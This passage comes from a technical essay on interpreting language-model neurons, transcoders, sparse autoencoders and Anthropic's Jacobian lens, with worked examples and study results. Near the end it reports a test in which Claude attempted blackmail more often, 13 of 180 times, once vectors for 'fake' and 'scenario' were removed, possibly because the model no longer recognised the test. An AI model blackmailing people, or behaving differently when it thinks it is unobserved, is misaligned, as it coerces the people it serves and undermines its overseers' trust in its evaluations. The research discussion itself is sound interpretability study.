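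However, a classifier's accuracy at identifying sports rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the first layers only scrambled the names, they would contain no usable information about sports. The layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones, which a pure scrambler wouldn't do. A weaker version of the scrambling hypothesis may still be true, since the MLP outputs were 60–70% of the way to losing the additive structure of the names. The team found this version very hard to prove or refute.

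The search did find one readable neuron, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which is more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Fixing its activation at its average raised the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, the neuron was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up on understanding the mechanism and argued that researchers can do without it. Memorised facts have little structure to exploit. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model remember that George Brett plays baseball, so there may be no meaningful intermediate steps to find. Researchers can instead treat these layers as an extension of the embedding table that gives each known name a vector, just as the table gives each token one. Nobody tries to explain why an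 entry in the embedding table contains particular numbers. Names are also few enough to list, unlike texts in general. The team expects that the computations that matter for safety mostly come later and use such facts instead of looking them up.

This is the best case for a black box in the middle of a language model, but it is only the limited kind that Wentworth's comment allows for. The box's output is a direction that means "plays baseball", an intermediate quantity that the team had to look inside the model to find. According to a footnote, it is also hard to check that one has found every fact the layers add without knowing the mechanism.

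The result counts against the readability claim, though a failed search doesn't prove there is nothing to find. The study had 1,500 facts and 50,000 neurons, most of which presumably also serve other purposes. Two years later, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* and built MLPs that store facts by design. They still described how trained models store facts as unclear.

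### Neurons that add up to an integral

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 59, 50 + 20 is 11. Small transformers learn this perfectly, and researchers have studied them so closely that many consider them well understood. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that earlier accounts didn't explain how the MLP works. Neel Nanda and others had described its inputs and outputs. Ziqian Zhong and others had tried every input to establish what it computes, which is possible with 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs but doesn't show how the MLP does it.

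The models Yip and colleagues studied have one layer and 512 neurons. The models represent each number a as the point at angle ka on a circle, where k sets how many times the numbers go around. Attention averages the points for a and b, which gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2. The correct answer is at the angle k(a + b), so the MLP has to double the angle.

Each neuron does this very badly. Apart from scaling, a neuron's activation is ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)], where φ is an angle particular to that neuron. Its effect on the logit of an answer c is proportional to cos(kc + 2φ). So each neuron is active for about half of the possible angles and always favours the same answers, whatever the sum is. But when many neurons have values of φ spread around the circle, their total effect approximates

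∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) × cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, as in the textbook method for estimating an area.

A small invented example shows how this works. Take a modulus of 10, so that neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, and five neurons with φ equal to 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. For 1 + 1, only the first and last are active, and equally so. This is what they add to the logits of the answers 0 to 4, per unit of activation:

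| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 |
| Last neuron | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

One neuron favours 0 and the other favours 4, but their total favours 2, the correct answer, and is negative for the answers 5 to 9. Someone who described both neurons by their top answers would describe each accurately but would not learn that the model can add.

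In the trained model that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the integral predicted the MLP's main output with an error of 3–5%. Without trying every input, they could prove only that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The gap between the measured error and this bound shows that they don't yet fully understand the approximation. Of the 151 models they trained, 100 had the required match between every neuron's input and output frequency, and in these the error was below 10% in 82% of cases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) have since proved that idealised networks of this general kind become accurate as the number of neurons grows.

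Even this account was incomplete at first, though one frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs, which would usually count as a very good description. The model's logits didn't quite fit the formula, which predicts weak answers for certain pairs of numbers. Most neurons also carry a fainter wave at twice the main frequency, and this wave strengthens the correct answer for exactly those pairs. The small part that a label misses can therefore matter, as Greenblatt worried about the French neuron.

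The readability claim holds in this model, since a single formula gives nearly every neuron's condition and effect. The endpoint claim also holds, as expected with one layer, because the formula involves only the two input numbers and the output. But describing each neuron is not enough to understand the model, because the explanation lies in how the values of φ are spread across hundreds of neurons, which no description of a single neuron contains. This counts against the black-box claim and makes the endpoint claim less valuable where it is true.

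### The same neurons on ordinary text

Few neurons take part in any of these tasks. The 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit are at most 0.06% of the model. Even if every task used a different 257, it would take almost 1,800 tasks to involve every neuron. Researchers also choose the neurons for their effect on the task, and usually choose tasks whose steps they already know, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Where no one could name an intermediate step in advance, as with matching athletes to their sports, the search for one mostly failed.

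A neuron's role in a task can also differ from its role elsewhere. Arora and colleagues traced Llama's answers to all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that matter only when the sum ends in a particular digit. They found some for every digit. The attribution of neuron 10677 in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly. These findings are unlikely to be due to chance, even with many neurons searched, because the same search found nothing similar for remainders after division by 3 or 7, which have no special role in decimal arithmetic.

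Yet the general descriptions of these neurons, which Transluce based on ordinary text, don't mention last digits. The one for neuron 10677 concerns the word "and" before items in a list. Another neuron helps with sums ending in 7, and its description is about years in texts on history and US presidents. This description hints at the neuron's role in sums, since its example years, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7. A neuron's general description and the account of its role in sums may each be correct for the text they came from. Understanding how a neuron helps with sums therefore doesn't show what it mostly does, and even a good general description may not reveal that role.

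In one measurement that didn't require choosing a task, ADAG took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the web text that activated them most, and calculated how much each earlier token contributed. The nearest eight tokens accounted for most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share came from further back, so a description based on the words around the most active token would often miss part of the cause. These neurons could still be interpretable, since a property such as the language or topic of a text also depends on many distant words. But a traced prompt of a dozen words leaves out much of what they normally respond to.

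## How much of the inner processing can other methods put into words?

Many neurons in the middle of a model have flat vocabulary projections, and many also activate, though more weakly, on unrelated texts. These neurons may compute things people have no words for, or their computation may be readable only when neurons are considered together. For example, if a layer spreads "Ireland" over forty neurons that each take part in a dozen other features, none of them will look like an Ireland neuron, even though the layer as a whole represents Ireland clearly.

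### Learning new units

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds x by adding up one fixed vector per number, scaled by that number. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise the average of

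‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the encoder's list).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many units or large activations. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Nobody specifies what the units should represent, so researchers have to describe them afterwards, usually with the same methods they use for neurons.

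The second term influences which units the autoencoder learns. Suppose a model represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so that a red square is (1, 1). An autoencoder with one unit for each property needs activations of 1 and 1, totalling 2. A single "red square" unit, whose vector has length 1 and points along the diagonal, needs an activation of only 1.41. Both options reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, but the second term is smaller for the single unit. An autoencoder with spare units may therefore learn "red square" even if the model always processes colour and shape separately.

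A *transcoder* learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In the simplest form, each unit works like a ReLU neuron, with a reading vector, a bias and an output vector. But a transcoder usually has many more units than the layer has neurons, and training keeps almost all of them at zero. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained a transcoder with about 262,000 units, 64 of them active on any token, for a layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B that has 10,240 neurons. Researchers can describe each unit's input by the texts that activate it and its output by projecting its output vector onto the vocabulary. A transcoder's unit represents a step from an input to an output, whereas an autoencoder's unit shows what is present at one point in the model. In a *cross-layer transcoder*, the type behind the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a unit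 reads at one layer and can write to several later ones.

A transcoder could establish a version of the readability claim, with learned units in place of neurons, but even a perfect one wouldn't establish the endpoint claim. A unit in layer 15 would still take input from units in earlier layers, so its description could be about an intermediate quantity.

### Two kinds of error

Neither tool copies the original model exactly. One measure of the error is the share of variance in a layer's output that the replacement leaves unexplained. Another is how far the next-token probabilities move when the replacement is put into the model. The two measures can rank replacements differently. Suppose a layer's output is (3, 4) and later layers use only the first number. A replacement output of (2, 4) is off by 1 and one of (3, 1) is off by 3, but only (2, 4) changes the prediction.

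Shabalin and Piotrowski used both measures to compare transcoders with plain neurons. For each token, they kept only the 50 or so most active neurons and set the rest to zero. They counted a gated neuron's positive and negative activations as two units, because the neuron responds to a different direction when it is strongly positive than when it is strongly negative (roughly the sum and the difference of its two reading vectors). The selected neurons alone did badly in Gemma 3 4B, with an error larger than the variance. After the team trained one linear correction for all tokens, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but the neurons' reconstruction error remained much higher.

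The team found the same pattern in other models and concluded that some of what transcoders reproduce doesn't affect the model's behaviour. That conclusion seems right, but they trained the correction partly on the change in predictions, which probably gave the neurons an advantage. In another test, on attribution graphs like those for the Dallas question, one family of transcoders did better than the neurons when both used 10 to 100 active units.

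A transcoder can also produce the right output for the wrong reason. To check for this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in their input. The cosine similarity between the responses was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the two respond in exactly the same way. So even when a transcoder's units have clear labels, they may describe a different computation from the layer's.

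### Neurons in disguise

The same study found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. It counted a feature as a *neuron feature* if its reading and output vectors both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 5.9% of the transcoder's units in the smallest model and 37.1% in the largest. They are active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in those layers. The early layers of Gemma 3 4B had almost no neuron features.

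The neuron features also explain most of what the transcoder gets right about the layer's responses. They matched the full transcoder's score of about 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

If a transcoder discovers units that the model really uses, training it again from a different random start should produce the same units. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this with transcoders of several sizes for one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

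| Units in the transcoder | Units that reappeared in a second run | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The largest transcoder had about 30 times as many units as the smallest, but only about twice as many reappeared. In the largest, 22,000 units reappeared, which is close to the 20,480 that results from counting each of the layer's neurons twice, once per sign. With one of the team's two training methods, many of the other units stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, so their exact directions are partly arbitrary.

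The team tested how well a language model can tell texts that activate one unit, either a neuron or a transcoder feature, from texts that activate another. On the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' did. This would be expected if many neurons are like the chess neuron described earlier, which has one clear theme in its strongest activations and several others in its weaker ones. A neuron feature is typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, so the transcoder may help mainly by leaving out the weaker activations.

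Learned features have a clear advantage over neurons in representing narrow things. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the most activating text for the transcoder feature that best detected each phrase contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the text for the best neuron almost never did. The figure for neurons rose to 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with far more neurons. Features can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and each also responds to other things. The transcoder combines small groups of neurons into features that respond only to red.

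*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) reaches a similar result without a transcoder, by building features from groups of neurons that are active together. These features matched sparse autoencoders on interpretability tests and steered the model's output better.

The wrong-unit explanation is probably right about some of the unreadable middle, especially the early layers and neurons' weaker activations. It is less convincing for late layers, where the learned units largely match the neurons. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of neurons can be about as small as circuits of features. But Shabalin and Piotrowski relied on automatic tests and studied mainly dense models without post-training. They looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders. In the two they examined, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less,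 so they doubted that those connections match the model's own computation.

### Readable features in a random network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) describes a more basic problem with the scores behind many of these comparisons. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. To score a description, the same language model read it alongside passages with certain tokens marked, and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

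In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was clearest in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. This may be why Sam Marks saw an obvious difference in Pythia-70m, the smallest of them. The scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector.

The control suggests an explanation. A network with random weights can't usefully predict text, but it still turns the same token into a similar vector each time. An autoencoder can find that vector, and "active on the word 'however'" is then an accurate description. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represented something more abstract. In the random models, features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

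A high score therefore shows that a description fits, but not that training produced anything worth describing. Heap and colleagues tested features rather than neurons, but the scoring method does not depend on that difference, so the same doubt applies to neurons' scores.

### Two features for "green"

Even in a trained model, a feature may be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features from a cross-layer transcoder that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. Both activated on text about green, mostly in computer code, and promoted tokens for "green". Suppressing one of them changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

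The two features differ in the later features they connect to. The first leads to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the second leads to features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked the model for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular question. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

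| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The endpoint claim relies on the kind of description in the second row, which did barely better than guessing here. The test used only ten groups, and it was deliberately hard for such descriptions because the features in each group look alike by those same measures. Still, it shows that two units can have nearly the same endpoint description and do different jobs. Olah's comparison with a program's variables, whose meaning depends on how the rest of the program uses them, also gives reason to expect this. Anthropic expects the method to work for any component that writes a vector to the residual stream, which would include neurons.

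### Must a feature be one of the model's own variables?

Suppose a model names coloured shapes, such as the red square from earlier, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. Someone could describe the model with two variables, colour and shape, or with four cases, red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. They could also list every picture they had tested with the model's answer. All three descriptions can be accurate on those pictures, but only the first matches how the model works.

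If a feature must be a variable in the model's own algorithm, the second and third descriptions are wrong. That standard is hard to meet because a large network may not have one clean algorithm, and researchers might not recognise it if it did. The convincing examples come from toy models trained on tasks such as modular addition, and even for those models researchers proposed more than one account of the MLP before settling on the integral described earlier.

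The four cases could still be useful. If the model behaves consistently within each case and differently between them, a tester can check four situations instead of every possible picture. Programmers test software in the same way. For memorised facts, such as celebrities' birthdays, a list may be the most accurate description available, because they follow no rule.

Still, a list of cases doesn't help with cases outside it, such as a green square. This is Lucius Bushnaq's objection about the unicorn, and the usefulness of case lists doesn't answer it.

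### The Jacobian lens

Autoencoders and transcoders produce units that people then have to describe in words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) starts with the words instead. For every token in the vocabulary, its *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, finds a direction in each layer that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later in the text.

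1. Run the model on a text, and calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer and position would change the final residual stream, both at that position and at all later ones. Each answer is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. This gives one matrix J per layer.
3. To read a residual stream h, compute softmax(W × norm(J h)), where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation.

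The logit lens is the special case of the J-lens in which J leaves h unchanged. In the first section's example, the stream's fourth coordinate has no direct effect on the "Dublin" logit, but a later neuron reads it and raises that logit. Suppose the later neuron is active in 30% of texts. A small increase in the fourth coordinate raises the logit one for one in those texts and has no effect in the others, so its average effect is 0.3. The J-lens includes this indirect effect, so its vector for "Dublin" is (0, 0, 1, 0.3), whereas the logit lens uses (0, 0, 1, 0).

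The tuned lens also corrects for later layers, but it is trained to predict the model's final output. On a question with the hidden step "Mars" and the answer "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". Of the three lenses, the J-lens predicts the next token least accurately but is best at finding known intermediate steps.

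The J-lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so enough of them could reproduce any activation. The team therefore counts only the part of an activation that a few vectors, usually at most 25, can reproduce with no negative weights. It calls the set of such combinations the *J-space*. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what the same number of random directions would explain.

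The J-lens output has recognisable content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. In earlier layers the words are mostly noise, and in the last few they are simply the next token. The team can't say whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or contain something the lens fails to read. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, but many name related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at any one point.

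### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens before it answers. The team swapped the stream's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, so that 5 and 1, for example, would become 1 and 5, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The model then answered 6. On 50 questions with one hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

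Swapping the hidden step worked best about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the answer did, which eases the worry that the "spider" vector might already contain some "8". In a sum with two hidden steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number was 21, then 42, and finally 49.

To find out whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the stream, the team derived a vector for each concept without using the lens. They split it into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside, then made the swaps with each part separately:

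| Task | Share of variance inside the J-space | Success using that part | Success using the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model was told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a question with a hidden step | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

Success in the first row means that the new item was among the model's top five answers, and success in the second row means that the new answer came first. The 28% fell to 6% when the team stopped the swap from changing the J-space in later layers. So the small part of the processing that can be put into words influences these tasks far more than its size suggests.

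Other tasks hardly use it. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the team swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Similarly, Claude can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the J-lens. If someone asks how long the line is, numbers appear, and swapping them changes the answer.

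Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on questions with hidden steps to nearly zero. It barely affected answers to multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment and grammar. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does.

### What this means for neurons

"Spider" is a token, but it appears in neither the question nor the answer. This is direct evidence that models compute intermediate quantities in the tasks that use the J-space, as the internal-processing claim says. It also shows that the output vocabulary can describe some of those quantities. This supports the endpoint claim only if "output" includes words the model might say in some other context, which makes it a much weaker claim about how a neuron affects the current prediction.

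The other 90% or more of the variance may still be readable. In automatic line-breaking, for example, Claude's character count stays out of the J-space, but earlier work at Anthropic found features for it that are most active at particular positions in a line. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that seven of eight such features closely tracked a single neuron. "Most active about 40 characters into a line" clearly describes such a feature in terms of the input, even though the model may never be about to say "forty". The 10% is a share of variance, so it doesn't mean that one neuron in ten is readable.

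One of the team's measurements concerns single neurons. They fed each MLP layer a vector pointing in one direction at a time and measured the length of the output. In the middle of the model, J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as long as random directions did. The output vectors of neurons in the previous layer produced outputs no longer than random directions did. This suggests that a typical neuron doesn't write a word into the J-space by itself, and that many neurons have to contribute to each word. The evidence is rough, because a real MLP layer never receives one direction alone and a typical value doesn't rule out a minority of neurons that write words by themselves.

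### Criticism and a partial replication

The paper compares the J-space to the *global workspace*, a theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, a critical essay, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness and objects to the method that the rest of the work depends on. The J-space paper takes no position on whether models have experiences. The lens does select directions by their effect on what the model says, so their effect on its reports is unsurprising. This objection applies less to the evidence from hidden steps, because the model never says "spider".

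Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, and their colleagues (2026) wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic invited, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They regard the finding as a landmark but also list differences from the brain. The theory predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, whereas Claude's J-space is a set of directions across ordinary units that also carry everything else. If this is right, we should not expect to find a separate group of readable workspace neurons.

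Neel Nanda's commentary reports that his group tried to repeat the experiments on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the results for translation and for spotting typing errors, but not those for rhyme and arithmetic. He thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step. The questions may have been too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are already closely related in the model's vector space.

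Nanda is still convinced that models keep intermediate results in some shared space, and that the J-lens gives a useful but noisy view of it. He is more cautious about interventions on longer texts. In one test, removing the vectors for words such as "fake" and "scenario" raised Claude's attempts at blackmail from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model may have stopped recognising that it was being tested, or the intervention may just have kept it from writing those words, which would affect what it wrote next.

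He also distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms, and says the J-lens mainly finds variables. The lens can show that "spider" is present after "the animal that spins webs", but not which neurons computed it or how.
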